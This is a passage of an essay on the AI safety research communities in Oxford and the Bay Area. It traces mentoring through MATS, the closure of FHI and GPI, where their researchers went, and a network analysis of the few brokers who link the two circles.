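Many of the later ones came through MATS (ML Alignment & Theory Scholars), a programme that pairs people new to AI safety with experienced researchers. According to 

According to Evans's account of his part of the MATS programme, *Truthful AI*, each scholar gets one to two hours a week alone with a mentor, and he strongly prefers scholars to work in Berkeley. MATS says he has mentored more than 30 people in all.

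Evans's mentees do much of the group's work. All six of his co-authors on the reversal curse paper are on his list of mentees for 2023. Only Evans gave an Oxford affiliation on that paper, and nobody gave a Berkeley one. The others listed two American universities, a British university, the British government's AI institute and the testing organisation Apollo Research, and one listed no institution. Four of his seven co-authors on the emergent misalignment paper were mentees, as were four of the seven on the subliminal learning paper.

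Unlike MATS, the Astra Fellowship can lead straight to a job. It offers six months of funding and a place in the Berkeley office, and it arranges visas for people from outside the United States. Evans recommends it on his homepage as a good way to join his team, and he expects to hire some fellows permanently.

Betley, for example, was a software developer for more than ten years before he turned to AI safety in 2023. He took the ARENA training course, then an Astra Fellowship, and then a job at Truthful AI, where he became the lead author of the paper on emergent misalignment. He now mentors MATS scholars alongside Evans. James Chua, another mentee from 2024, also works at Truthful AI. Experienced researchers who want a job there can write to Chua instead of Evans.

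Without such a programme, a newcomer who wanted to work with Evans would need to know him or someone willing to introduce them. Evans would then have to find the money and, for a foreigner, perhaps a visa. A fellowship replaces these arrangements with an application, due by 10 October for the January 2026 intake, and is open to people unknown in Berkeley. Once former fellows start to choose and teach new ones, this route no longer depends entirely on the person whose contacts started it.

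The group still depends on Evans to some degree. His papers presumably attract applicants, and it is unclear how well the group would recruit without him. It also depends on its funder, Open Philanthropy, which recommended $660,000 for research projects in the winter 2024–25 round of MATS. The foundation was therefore paying for both Evans's group and one of the programmes that supplied it with people.

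### Constellation

Truthful AI works from Constellation, a shared office in Berkeley for people in AI safety, which also runs the Astra Fellowship. Constellation serves much the same purpose as the common lunch room at Trajan House in Oxford. It hosts weekly talks, often by people from AI companies. In December 2025, Joe Carlsmith of Anthropic spoke there about how human-like an AI's motives need to be. He planned to leave more time for discussion than for the talk (Carlsmith, 2025, *Video and transcript of talk on human-like-ness in AI safety*).

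Constellation advertises that "some papers only exist because their authors met" there. It doesn't name those papers, but it features the subliminal learning paper directly below the claim. Sam Marks of Anthropic, who co-wrote that paper, had already written with Evans in 2024, so the two hardly needed a chance meeting in 2025. Marks also credits conversations at Constellation with shaping his views on which safety research matters most, which is easier to believe. An office can do a great deal for a field by changing what people work on, even if they already knew each other.

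### Where the mentees went

Eleven of the 39 mentees Evans lists have worked at OpenAI or Anthropic. His list also includes people who went to a trading firm and to Salesforce, so it doesn't look like a selection of his successes in AI safety.

Evans's move to Berkeley made little difference to the share of the people he mentored who went to the two San Francisco companies. Three of the twelve he mentored between 2016 and 2018 (25%) have worked at one of them, as have eight of the 27 he has mentored since then (30%). The groups are too small for this difference to be meaningful, and the earlier group has also had more years in which to change jobs.

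The change is clearer in London. Three of the early mentees went to DeepMind, but none of the later ones is listed there. Four of the later group have worked at the UK's AI Security Institute, and two are at Apollo Research, which is also in London and lists Evans among its advisers. His Berkeley programme has therefore sent people to Britain, though not to Oxford, as well as bringing them to California. In the 2024 copy of Evans's homepage, one mentee, Ryan Carey, was still a doctoral student at Oxford and a researcher at FHI. The newer copy lists Carey at the trading firm Optiver and nobody at Oxford.

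## The Oxford institutes close and their people disperse, 2020–2026

Evans's group in Berkeley grew while FHI shrank. FHI had around 40 staff shortly before the pandemic, but by June 2022 it was back to its 2017 staffing level, according to Ough. FHI closed in April 2024, and GPI closed fifteen months later. Most of the people whose next posts are known stayed in the same field, but few went to California.

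### The freeze

A hiring freeze began at FHI in late 2020. Sandberg writes that the philosophy faculty imposed it and also stopped FHI from raising money, while Ough attributes the freeze to the university. Officials occasionally relaxed the hiring freeze after negotiation, but FHI could no longer count on replacing anyone who left.

The freeze could have emptied the institute without any dismissals. FHI gave contracts of two or three years, so if it could neither extend them nor hire replacements, everyone who worked there in late 2020 would have gone by late 2023. It is unconfirmed whether the freeze covered extensions as well as new posts. Sandberg writes that FHI lost lead researchers and, above all, junior ones because of it.

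FHI had money for jobs it could not fill. In 2018 Open Philanthropy, a foundation in San Francisco, awarded it what was then the largest donation in the philosophy faculty's history, but a large part of the money was never spent. Sandberg blames the faculty's limited capacity to process new hires, and then the freezes.

The Global Priorities Institute belonged to the same faculty and evidently went on hiring, which is evidence against the freeze being an ordinary economy measure like the hiring pauses at many universities during the pandemic. The institute still listed three predoctoral fellows in early 2025. These are short training posts for people who have not started a doctorate, so the three are very unlikely to have been there since 2020.

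Former FHI staff told Ough that they thought the restrictions were meant to throttle their work. They had long complained about the faculty's procedures. One administrator invented a joke unit called "the Oxford", equal to the effort of reading and writing 308 emails. It had taken that many to get one small grant into FHI's account after the funder and the university had both approved it.

But FHI was also difficult to work with. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, its former administrator, wrote that it "constantly incurred heavy costs for being uncooperative". University staff criticized its researchers for using Gmail instead of Outlook and for travelling without risk assessments. FHI once bought a SIM card for a guest and forgot to cancel it, so the faculty had to pay the monthly charges.

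These petty matters probably counted for less than a disagreement about the institute's purpose. Niel Bowerman, its assistant director from 2015 to 2017, told Ough that the faculty valued heavily cited papers in prestigious journals, whereas FHI valued "cool ideas that could improve the world". FHI had also outgrown the faculty that housed it, and most FHI staff were not philosophers.

FHI turned to its Californian connection for help, asking Open Philanthropy to suggest to the university's vice-chancellor that the institute should have more autonomy. FHI staff told Ough that this was badly received. Open Philanthropy could pay for FHI's research, but it had little power over how Oxford ran a department, and its intervention may have made the faculty more suspicious.

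### Departures before the end

GovAI, FHI's largest team, became independent in 2021. Owen Cotton-Barratt then resigned in August. The freeze had already stopped the training programme he had built, the Research Scholars Programme, from taking new people.

Cotton-Barratt explained himself in a letter to Bostrom, which he shared with FHI's staff and some of its allies. He praised Bostrom's intellectual leadership but said he delegated poorly and put his own research ahead of the institute's relationship with the university. The letter reached the philosophy faculty, though not through Cotton-Barratt. Bostrom told Ough that the letter was well meant but "set us back administratively by about a year".

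Cotton-Barratt wrote the letter nearly three years before FHI closed, when he still hoped the institute would improve. That makes it harder to dismiss as evidence than criticism made after the closure.

FHI had meanwhile moved from its cramped offices in the city centre to Trajan House, beside the Centre for Effective Altruism and similar nonprofits. Its staff now shared a building with many of the people who took their ideas most seriously, which should have partly made up for the loss of colleagues. But the senior researchers came in less often than before, and boxes stood unopened for months. FHI also remained subject to the university's rules, which, for instance, barred its staff from the nap room that the nonprofits' staff could use.

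Tanya Singh, who ran much of FHI's administration and sometimes worked 22 hours a day, left in June 2022. The faculty replaced her with a part-time administrator who worked a fraction of her hours. That summer many people from Trajan House travelled to and from the Bahamas, where Sam Bankman-Fried's company FTX was based. They seemed to have found a rich new donor, but FTX collapsed in the autumn.

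In January 2023, after learning that a critic was about to publish an email he wrote in 1996, Bostrom published an apology for the offensive claims it made about race and intelligence. The university suspended him while it investigated, and for about seven months he could not contact his colleagues or work for FHI. In August the university told him that it did not consider him a racist and thought his apology sincere, and he returned to his post.

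FHI's senior staff looked for a way to save the institute. They considered joining one of the university's colleges, transferring to the physics faculty, and appointing a chief executive to manage the institute while Bostrom directed the research. They also discussed leaving the university, as GovAI had, but were reluctant to give up the connection with Oxford.

That reluctance probably made the dispersal worse. GovAI left with its team intact and still operates, but FHI stayed until it had little left to move. Bostrom told Ough that he wished he had "pulled the plug" in 2019 or 2020, when FHI was at or near its largest.

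### The closure and the university's explanation

In late 2023 the faculty announced that it would not renew the contracts of FHI's remaining staff. Lewis Hammond, an AI researcher who had joined FHI in 2019, learned in March 2024 that it was closing from a university IT worker, who told him he would have to return his computer. FHI closed on 16 April 2024.

FHI's closing statement blamed "increasing administrative headwinds" within the faculty. Sandberg's final report is blunter and describes "a gradual suffocation by Faculty bureaucracy".

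The university has published only a few sentences in reply. It said that it regularly considers how best to organise its research, and that it had done so before deciding to close FHI. It recognised the institute's "important contribution to this emerging field" and said it expected researchers elsewhere in Oxford to continue the work. When Ough sent the university detailed questions, it replied with the same statement.

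Bostrom says the university told him privately that it lacked the capacity to manage FHI, and that the 1996 email had nothing to do with the decision. Oxford has not contradicted him. The timing also supports his account, since the freeze began more than two years before the email came to light. In the EA Forum discussion *FHI has shut down yesterday*, a commenter who had been consulted in a review of FHI's position at Oxford wrote that relations were already "highly dysfunctional" before the controversy.

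Nearly all the detail therefore comes from FHI's side. Sandberg worked there almost from the start, and Ough relied mainly on its former staff because the university and the chair of the faculty declined to answer. The faculty, after years of unanswered paperwork, might describe events rather differently. Asterisk, which published Ough's article, receives money from Open Philanthropy, FHI's largest funder, as the article discloses.

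Ough notes in his book that within four months of FHI's closure, the university announced a Human-Centered AI Lab in the philosophy faculty, with entirely new staff. The people who had worked on AI at FHI therefore had no obvious successor to move to within the faculty.

### The last senior staff

None of the five best-known researchers still at FHI in its final years is known to have taken a job in California afterwards.

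Bostrom told The Guardian that he had resigned from Oxford after the closure (*Oxford shuts down institute run by Elon Musk-backed philosopher*). His website then described him as principal researcher at the Macrostrategy Research Initiative, whose location and staff are unconfirmed. Anders Sandberg joined the Mimir Center for Long Term Futures Research, a new institute in Stockholm.

Toby Ord stayed in Oxford and went to work on AI governance at the Oxford Martin School. Stuart Armstrong co-founded a start-up that is trying to develop safe AI and became its chief mathematician. Eric Drexler, who had originally come from California, continued to work on AI governance and strategy, but his employer and location are unconfirmed.

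Moving to another city is a lot to ask of researchers this far into their careers, and their reputations let them continue their work almost anywhere. Researchers in their twenties whose contracts were running out had more reason to go where the jobs were. The junior staff who left between 2020 and 2023 would therefore be a better test of whether the freeze sent people to the Bay Area. Sandberg writes that they "have gone on to great things", but he doesn't list where they went.

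### GPI closes too

The Global Priorities Institute (GPI) closed at the end of July 2025. Its farewell page summarises its research and includes lists that make it possible to trace some of its people. The institute gives no reason there for closing, adding only that a community of interested researchers will take up many of its lines of research.

Ough had earlier pointed to GPI as proof that an institute of this kind could survive in the philosophy faculty. He wrote that it was less zany than FHI and easier for academics to recognise as scholarship. Its founding director was the Oxford philosopher Hilary Greaves. Her successor, the economist Eva Vivalt, took leave from the University of Toronto, as she explained in *Current plans as the incoming director of the Global Priorities Institute*. GPI published in leading philosophy and economics journals.

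GPI closed without a stated reason, even though it followed academic norms. Oxford may have been hostile to both institutes, but GPI may equally have run out of money or of people willing to direct it, so we can infer little from its closure about why FHI closed.

The best record of where GPI's staff went covers the most junior of them. GPI hired graduates for a year or more of economic research before they applied for doctorates, and it lists fourteen places they went on to. Nine are in the United States, including one each at Berkeley and Stanford. The others are two at the London School of Economics and one each at Oxford, Toulouse and Zurich. Only two of the fourteen are in the Bay Area, and neither counts as a move into the Bay Area circle, because both were doctoral places.

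William MacAskill, who helped found GPI and was a senior research fellow there until 2025, joined Forethought, a new Oxford nonprofit. The later jobs of most other philosophers and economists on GPI's last staff list are unconfirmed.

GPI had connections with California that did not depend on anyone moving there. Nick Beckstead, who had by then long lived in the Bay Area, wrote a paper with GPI's Teruji Thomas about tiny chances of enormous benefits. They showed that any theory of how to weigh such chances has one of two unattractive consequences, unless it denies that if A is better than B, and B better than C, then A is better than C. Either it requires giving up a sure good for a minuscule chance of something vast, or it requires refusing a vast improvement to avoid a minuscule extra risk. Carl Shulman wrote with another GPI philosopher, Elliott Thornley, on how much governments should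 spend to prevent catastrophes.

### Aschenbrenner and Trammell

Leopold Aschenbrenner, the FHI intern who later joined OpenAI, was associated with both institutes but was not a regular employee of either. GPI published his paper "Existential Risk and Growth" in its working paper series in 2020, and a later version with the economist Philip Trammell as first author in 2024.

The paper addresses the familiar worry that new technology makes civilisation more dangerous and so growth should slow down. It argues that the danger could rise for a time and later fall, because as people get richer they gain less from another television and more from staying alive to enjoy what they have, so they may spend a larger share of their income on safety.

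If so, faster growth raises the risk in each year but reduces the number of dangerous years. In an invented example, the dangerous period lasts 100 years with a 0.2% chance of catastrophe in each, for a total risk of about 18%. If faster growth cuts the period to 50 years but raises the annual risk to 0.3%, the total falls to about 14%. The conclusion depends on people spending more on safety as they get richer, and a company racing to build AI may not do that.

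Both institutes could claim Aschenbrenner, which shows how easily a list of former Oxford people can grow. GPI's publication list uses symbols to mark staff and affiliates, and his name has neither, so GPI did not count him as either. The list marks Trammell as a research affiliate. He went on writing about growth and AI, including a survey, with the economist Anton Korinek, of how very capable AI could affect the economy. His post since GPI closed is unconfirmed.

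### Two philosophers at Anthropic

Amanda Askell and Joe Carlsmith both took the BPhil, Oxford's two-year graduate degree in philosophy, and now work at Anthropic on the character of its AI model, Claude. Judging by the dates, their path from Oxford to San Francisco was rather long and indirect.

Askell finished her BPhil in 2011 with a thesis called *Objective Epistemic Consequentialism*. She then completed a doctorate at New York University (NYU) in 2018 on infinite ethics, the problem of comparing possible worlds that contain infinitely many people. If two such worlds each contain an infinite amount of happiness, it is hard to say that one is better, even if everybody in it is better off. She joined OpenAI that November, according to the encyclopedia article *Amanda Askell*.

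She worked on OpenAI's policy team. Her *About Me* page describes her research there on AI safety via debate, in which two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question and a person judges between them. She also worked with Miles Brundage, who had come from FHI. She has led Anthropic's personality alignment team since 2021, according to Wikipedia's *Amanda Askell*, and has played a large part in shaping Claude's constitution, which sets out the values and behaviour Anthropic wants Claude to have.

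Askell took her first job in San Francisco seven years after her Oxford degree and has no documented post at any Oxford institute, so she does not count as someone who moved between the circles. Her other early tie is to effective altruism. She has been involved since about 2010, when the movement was still largely based in Oxford, and is a member of Giving What We Can, the charity Ord and MacAskill started there. Effective altruism may have influenced her more than the degree did, but anyone can join it from anywhere.

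Carlsmith is closer to a mover. He finished the BPhil in June 2014 and began a doctorate at NYU in 2016, but spent the 2017–18 academic year back in Oxford. *Carlsmith CV* also lists work as a research assistant to Toby Ord on *The Precipice*, Ord's 2020 book on existential risk. In autumn 2018 he joined Open Philanthropy in San Francisco.

Carlsmith's assistantship may have been a post at FHI, where Ord worked, or Ord may have hired him privately. If it was at FHI, Carlsmith moved from the Oxford circle to the Bay Area one in 2018. The dates of the job are unconfirmed, but in either case he left before the freeze, so FHI's troubles did not cause his departure.

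He stayed at Open Philanthropy for seven years, first as a research analyst and finally as a senior adviser, and wrote about large questions of the kind FHI had specialised in. In November 2025 he moved to Anthropic, where he helps to design Claude's character and constitution. There he works on the same small problem as Askell, another philosopher who had studied in Oxford. Both employers were in San Francisco, so his move didn't add a link between the two regions.

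Both of them went to NYU between Oxford and California, so crediting Oxford alone requires a reason to exclude NYU. Universities with strong philosophy departments train many people who might do this work. But Oxford gave Carlsmith a year near Ord while Ord was writing a book about existential risk, and few other places could have offered that.

### The study of AI welfare

Robert Long, another philosopher with an NYU doctorate, led FHI's programme on digital minds, which began during the pandemic. Its researchers studied what follows for ethics and policy if AI systems can have experiences. Part of this subject is AI welfare, which concerns whether things can go well or badly for an AI system itself and, if so, what its makers would owe it.

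Long moved from FHI to San Francisco, probably in 2022 or 2023, for a fellowship at the Center for AI Safety. In 2023 he and Patrick Butlin, who was still at FHI, led a large group of scientists and philosophers in writing a report on whether AI could be conscious. They worked out what several leading theories of consciousness would each require of a computer system and made a checklist of the requirements, without trying to decide which theory is right. They concluded that no system at the time met enough of the requirements to be a strong candidate for consciousness, but they saw no obvious technical barrier to building one that did.

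Butlin later moved to GPI, which lists him as staff, so he stayed in Oxford when FHI closed. He and Long worked together again on "Taking AI Welfare Seriously" (2024), which they wrote with eight others, including the NYU philosophers Jeff Sebo and David Chalmers. They argued that there is a realistic chance that some AI systems will soon be conscious or have interests of their own. They said companies should therefore acknowledge the question publicly, start assessing their systems for signs of consciousness, and prepare policies for treating them with appropriate concern. Another co-author, Kyle Fish, joined Anthropic in 2024 to work on AI welfare.

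Long, who is based in California, founded Eleos AI Research, a nonprofit that studies the subject. Butlin joined him there after GPI, probably in 2025. The dates of both posts are unconfirmed, as is whether Butlin moved to California for his.

Research on digital minds fared well despite the closure of the Oxford institutes. GPI took up the subject as FHI declined, and its philosophy list alone includes nine publications on it. GPI's psychologists also asked researchers and the public whether AI systems can have experiences. By the time GPI closed, there was a nonprofit dedicated to the work and at least one person doing it inside an AI company. It helped that Long and Butlin had kept writing together after Long left Oxford, so the project never depended on their sharing an employer.

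### Forethought and a move to Oxford

Tom Davidson made the clearest move in the other direction. He worked at Open Philanthropy on how fast AI might improve once it is nearly as capable as people, and is now a senior research fellow at Forethought, a nonprofit company in Oxford. The month he changed jobs is unconfirmed.

At Open Philanthropy, Davidson built on an earlier estimate of when human-level AI would arrive. That estimate compared the computing power such a system might need with how fast the power available for training was growing. It gave a date of about 2050, which its author later revised to about 2040. The blogger Scott Alexander, excerpted in the wiki entry *Open Philanthropy*, described such reports as part of a long argument with MIRI. Researchers at the foundation expected a comparatively gradual change, while those at MIRI expected a sudden one. Alexander warned that even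 Davidson's gradual version would not seem very gradual to anyone living through it.

Davidson continued working on that question at Forethought. On its *About us* page, Forethought predicts that once AI can replace human researchers, a century of progress could happen in a few years. It studies how people should prepare, from controlling the AI systems to deciding what rights digital minds should have.

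Davidson counts as having moved from the Bay Area circle to the Oxford one under the rule used for the two circles, because Open Philanthropy's main office is in San Francisco and no public page links his old job to another office. But the foundation employed people in many places, so he may have lived in Britain all along.

MacAskill had been an associate professor of philosophy at Oxford, according to Forethought's *William MacAskill* page, before he joined Forethought, a nonprofit in the same city. Max Dalton, Forethought's co-founder and director, was a researcher at FHI and later ran the Centre for Effective Altruism, according to The Org's *Max Dalton* profile. Fin Moorhouse went from FHI to the grantmaker Longview Philanthropy and then to Forethought.

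Ough writes that at least some of FHI's "old band", including Ord and Moorhouse, had reunited at Forethought by 2025. That was fair at the time but may be less accurate now. Forethought's undated team list of fourteen people does not include Ord, Moorhouse or Cotton-Barratt. Forethought lists affiliates and fellows separately, so the three may still be connected with it. Several of the fourteen are newer recruits whose earlier posts are unconfirmed.

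Moorhouse was still at Forethought in the spring of 2026. The *Fin Moorhouse* page of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center listed him as a research fellow at Forethought for a talk on 10 April, and he had published a paper with MacAskill two weeks earlier. It is unconfirmed whether he has left since. Nobody in this group is known to have moved between the circles in 2026.

Forethought's subject is similar to FHI's, and it also pursues questions that most academics would consider premature. Because it is independent, it avoids FHI's problem with the university, but it can't offer young researchers the Oxford name that FHI's senior staff were so reluctant to lose. It publishes mostly on its own website and sends its findings to think tanks, policymakers and AI companies.

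Private donors fund Forethought, which reported in its *2025 Fundraiser* that Longview and Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) had both evaluated it and were recommending it to donors. Coefficient Giving, a San Francisco foundation, therefore again has some influence over which long-term research is done in Oxford, though possibly only as an adviser to other donors.

The two places are also working on the same subject. In March 2026 MacAskill and Davidson published "The importance of AI character", followed within a week by a paper arguing that AI systems should sometimes help people or society on their own initiative. Askell and Carlsmith have to answer these questions when they help decide how Claude should behave. How far Anthropic has used Forethought's papers is unconfirmed.

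### An "FHI of the West"

The most direct attempt to replace FHI came from Berkeley. Within days of the closure, Oliver Habryka asked on LessWrong who would join or fund a successor there. He runs Lightcone Infrastructure, the nonprofit that operates LessWrong and owns a campus in central Berkeley. In *Express interest in an “FHI of the West”*, he wrote that people no longer had anywhere to think about humanity's future in an open-ended way, with colleagues they saw every day and someone else to handle the visas and accounts.

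He named one partial exception, the Open Philanthropy team that Carlsmith was then on, but did not think such work belonged at a foundation. He was fairly confident that he could raise money and run the place, but less sure that enough good researchers would want to come.

The comments on *Express interest in an FHI of the West* contain some of the best descriptions of what Berkeley lacked. One writer, who had spent time at FHI, compared it with Constellation, the shared office where Evans's group works. The writer guessed that if someone brought a model of how aliens might build advanced AI to Constellation, people would chat about it for fifteen minutes over lunch and go back to work. At FHI, four people might spend three hours discussing it at a whiteboard, and one might volunteer to draft the paper.

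Someone who works at Constellation replied that the difference was mostly in the jobs, since employers there pay people to do particular things, whereas FHI had paid its researchers to follow their own interests. This seems right but incomplete. The first writer answered that even people at FHI with other main jobs used to join in, because the freedom some people had there gradually affected everyone's habits.

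The same writer advised Habryka to first find two or three outstanding research leaders, since Bostrom's judgement about which questions mattered had held FHI together. Habryka could then invite people for a week or two, and later for paid visits of one to three months, without asking anyone to leave a job for an institute that did not yet exist.

Another commenter objected to the name, writing that Lightcone belonged to a Berkeley tradition, formed by MIRI and similar groups, that had often been close to FHI's thinking but also often in tension with it. Habryka agreed that he should not use the name if he opened anything. After almost twenty years of visits, joint papers and shared donors, at least some people who knew both places still believed the two communities thought differently.

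After FTX went bankrupt, its estate sued Lightcone over money from FTX's charitable fund, and Habryka thought it unwise to start an institute under an organisation that was being sued. Jaan Tallinn, the Skype co-founder who used to visit FHI, helped provide $1.7 million towards a settlement. Lightcone's November 2024 appeal for donations, *(The) Lightcone is nothing without its people*, described a fall in its annual budget from $8 million to $3 million. Open Philanthropy had stopped funding Lightcone.

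After the lawsuit ended, Habryka hoped to return to the plan on a small scale. A year later he was still thinking about it but had decided that "FHI of the West" was probably the wrong description of what he wanted. By then a few resident scholars were working at Lightcone's campus, and some writers had used a stay there as a first step towards moving to the Bay Area. Whether he took the plan further in 2026 is unconfirmed.

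## How much the two circles depend on a few people

FHI appears in nearly every career described so far, yet people in Oxford and the Bay Area kept working together after it closed. It is harder to say how they would have managed without certain people. Someone with dozens of contacts in both places may be easier to replace than someone who has only two but is the only person who knows both. Researchers who study social networks use a measure called betweenness to estimate how much a person connects others.

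### Betweenness

Draw each person as a point and join two points if the people know each other. The shortest path between two people is the chain of acquaintances with the fewest steps, and a person has high betweenness if many of these paths run through them. Freeman, Borgatti and White (1991), in *Centrality in valued graphs*, give the formula for a person *x* as:

$$C_B(x) = \sum_{j<k} \frac{g_{jk}(x)}{g_{jk}}$$

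Here $g_{jk}$ is the number of shortest paths between two other people, *j* and *k*, and $g_{jk}(x)$ is the number of those that pass through *x*. The sum covers every pair that does not include *x*. A network of *n* people has $(n^2-3n+2)/2$ such pairs, and dividing the sum by that number gives a score between 0 and 1.

Suppose three people in Oxford all know each other, three people in Berkeley all know each other, and the only link between the groups is X, who knows all six. Of the 15 pairs that don't include X, six are in the same city and know each other directly. The other nine have one person in each city. They can reach each other only through X and would lose contact if X left. X's score is therefore 9/15, or 0.6.

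When we add Y, who also knows all six people but doesn't know X, each of the nine pairs that span the two cities has two equally short paths, one through X and one through Y. X gets half the credit for each pair, and there are 21 pairs that don't include X, so X's score falls to 4.5/21, or about 0.21, even though X knows the same people as before. If X leaves, Y still connects the groups, but Y's score rises to 0.6, and the groups would lose touch if Y left too.

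LibreTexts' *Betweenness Centrality* illustrates this with a professor whose request to the head of the university must pass through several officials, each of whom can delay it. A professor with posts in two departments can send the request through both, and so depends less on any one official.

A high score doesn't always mean that a person is indispensable. Suppose one person in Oxford becomes friends with one person in Berkeley in the first network, without Y. The two groups would then stay connected if X left. But X's score falls only to 0.4, because four of the pairs are two steps apart through X and three steps apart through the two friends.

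People don't always pass news along the shortest route, and Freeman and his co-authors wanted a measure that allowed for this. They proposed treating each tie between two people as a pipe of limited capacity, then calculating how much of the greatest possible flow between any two people has to go through a third. Take an Oxford colleague and a Berkeley colleague, neither of whom is one of the two friends. If every pipe carries one unit, three units can flow between them, and two must pass through X, whereas the older measure gives X full credit for that pair. For a small network, it is simpler to delete a person and see who loses contact.

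### Brokers and structural holes

The sociologist Ronald Burt, in his 1992 book *Structural Holes*, gave that name to the gap between two groups that have few links. Someone who spans the gap hears things that most people in each group don't know, and can decide what to pass on. Burt also devised a measure called constraint, which is high for people whose contacts all know each other. *Structural hole centrality* gives the formula as:

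$$c_w = \sum_v \left(p_{wv} + \sum_u p_{wu}\,p_{uv}\right)^2$$

The sum runs over *w*'s contacts *v*. The term $p_{wv}$ is the share of *w*'s attention that goes directly to *v*, and the inner sum adds the share that reaches *v* through mutual acquaintances. In the network where X alone joins the two cities and everyone divides their attention equally among their contacts, X has a constraint of about 0.46 and the other six have about 0.81 each. X has more freedom because three of X's contacts can reach the other three only through X.

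In 1989, the sociologists Roger Gould and Roberto Fernandez classified brokers by the groups they belong to. A *gatekeeper* brings outside information into their own group, as Beckstead did when he presented FHI's case to his colleagues at Open Philanthropy. A *representative* carries their own group's views to outsiders, as Bostrom did for FHI. A *liaison* connects two groups and belongs to neither, like Robin Hanson in Virginia. The other two types connect people within a single group. A *coordinator* is a member of that group, and an *itinerant broker* is an outsider, such as a visitor from Oxford who introduces two researchers in Berkeley.

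Gatekeepers are easier to replace than liaisons. A foundation that loses a gatekeeper can hire another person who knows the field, but nobody advertises a vacancy for a liaison.

### Twelve careers

The table below lists twelve people with a role in each circle. It covers only the organisations described at the start: FHI, GPI and the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) in Oxford, and MIRI, Open Philanthropy, the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), OpenAI and Anthropic in the Bay Area. CEA here includes the charity that legally housed it and the careers adviser 80,000 Hours.

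| Person | Oxford | Bay Area |
|---|---|---|
| Stuart Armstrong | FHI | MIRI (associate) |
| Nick Beckstead | FHI; CEA (trustee) | Open Philanthropy |
| Miles Brundage | FHI | OpenAI |
| Paul Christiano | FHI (associate) | OpenAI; Open Philanthropy (adviser) |
| Michael Cohen | FHI | CHAI |
| Daniel Dewey | FHI | Open Philanthropy |
| Owain Evans | FHI | CHAI (visiting scholar) |
| Katja Grace | FHI (associate) | MIRI (AI Impacts) |
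| Jan Leike | FHI | OpenAI |
| Jade Leung | FHI | OpenAI |
| Zachary Robinson | CEA | Open Philanthropy |
| Carl Shulman | FHI (associate); CEA (80,000 Hours) | MIRI; Open Philanthropy (adviser) |

Nobody in the table had a role at GPI. The table omits Leike's job at Anthropic because he started it the month after FHI closed, too late to link the two.

Shulman has a part in four links between organisations, the most of the twelve people. Beckstead and Christiano tie for second with two each, so the next table gives the count without Shulman and each of them in turn. The last column counts only people who held staff posts at both organisations, leaving out associates, advisers, trustees and visitors.

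| Link | All twelve | Without Shulman and Beckstead | Without Shulman and Christiano | Staff posts only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FHI–Open Philanthropy | 4 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| FHI–OpenAI | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| FHI–MIRI | 3 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| CEA–Open Philanthropy | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| FHI–CHAI | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| CEA–MIRI | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Five of the six links remain if you remove the two best-connected people, whichever pair you choose. The link that disappears, between CEA and MIRI, rested on a job that Shulman held briefly in 2012, and it probably mattered little. The count understates the link between CEA and Open Philanthropy, because at least two other Open Philanthropy staff members, Claire Zabel and Eli Rose, sat on CEA's boards.

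Job histories can miss connections between institutes. The last column, which counts only staff posts, has a zero for FHI and MIRI, even though their researchers wrote papers together and spent two separate weeks working side by side in Oxford.

The counts also combine people from different years, which makes the links look stronger than they were at any one time. Four people connect FHI with OpenAI, more than connect most other pairs. But Christiano left OpenAI in 2021, Leung had left by October 2023, and Leike and Brundage left in 2024.

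The table includes these twelve people because they link the two circles, so it can show whether a link depends on one person or several, but not how common such moves are. Measuring that would require a full list of everyone who left an institute, like the one FHI published for its first research scholars, few of whom went to California. The twelve are also better known than most of their colleagues. The counts are minimums, since any junior staff who made the same moves would add to them.

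### Two studies of co-authors

A larger test needs data on lesser-known people, and the author lists of papers are the obvious source. In 2026 social science doctoral students published *What holds AI safety together?*, a study of 200 papers from 2015 to 2025 with 1,815 authors at 363 institutions. The study linked any two people who had written a paper together, and gave less weight to links from papers with many authors. A link from a two-author paper had a weight of 1, and a link from a ten-author paper had a third of that.

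More than 95% of the authors belonged to a single connected network. We can infer almost nothing from this about how much the network depends on a few people. The imaginary network with X in the middle is 100% connected, but it becomes disconnected when X leaves.

Fewer than 10% of the authors studied gave different affiliations on different papers, but they made up over 60% of those above the 75th percentile for betweenness. Most had moved in mid-career, often between universities and companies, rather than as students taking a first job. The study concludes that a small group of such people keeps the field connected.

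Prolific authors would dominate both groups in this comparison even if moving jobs did nothing to connect anyone, because having several affiliations and having a betweenness above zero both require at least two papers. An author with only one paper in the collection can't list different affiliations on different papers. Such an author also has a betweenness of zero, because that paper already connects all of the author's contacts to each other.

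The percentages suggest that this matters. A tenth of all authors can't make up 60% of the top quarter, because that would be 15% of all authors. Both figures can be right only if fewer than a sixth of authors are above the 75th percentile, which can happen if most are tied at zero. A fairer comparison would be between authors who changed affiliation and authors with the same number of papers who did not.

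The students also mapped the institutions, giving a ten-author paper more weight if its authors were split evenly between two institutions than if nine came from one. Universities were the most central, while Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind published the most papers but collaborated less with others. Institutions were only slightly more likely to work with their own kind than with other kinds, scoring 0.087 on the study's scale from −1 to 1.

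The students chose the papers by hand, starting from well-known ones and checking their selection against four reading lists. One list came from LessWrong and another from CHAI, so work that people in Berkeley admire had a good chance of being included. Commenters on *What holds AI safety together?* thought 200 papers were too few, and one pointed out that the MATS mentoring programme alone had contributed to about 185. Fellows on such programmes may also give their university as their affiliation, which would make universities look more central than they are. The students agreed that they should repeat the analysis with more papers.

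The study's main limitation here is that it compares sectors, not cities. One commenter noticed that the map placed Anthropic near Oxford and DeepMind near Berkeley, the reverse of what their addresses would suggest, though it would be unwise to read much into positions on a diagram. If someone labelled the 363 institutions by location, the same data could show how many paths between Oxford and the Bay Area run through people who have worked in both.

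The connection between AI safety and AI ethics, the study of present harms such as biased or unaccountable systems, does depend on relatively few people. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, collected 6,442 papers on the two subjects from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. They built a network of the 4,564 authors with at least two papers. About 83% of collaborations stayed within one field, and the 1% of authors with the most co-authors, roughly 46 people, lay on 58% of the shortest paths between the fields.

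Most of the concentration behind the 58% figure comes from the general shape of the network, in which a few people write with very many others. When Roytburg and Miller shuffled the labels "safety" and "ethics" at random among the same authors, the top 1% still carried 52.9% of the paths, so the divide between the fields adds about five percentage points. When they instead rewired the links at random, keeping each author's number of co-authors, the figure was 38.3%.

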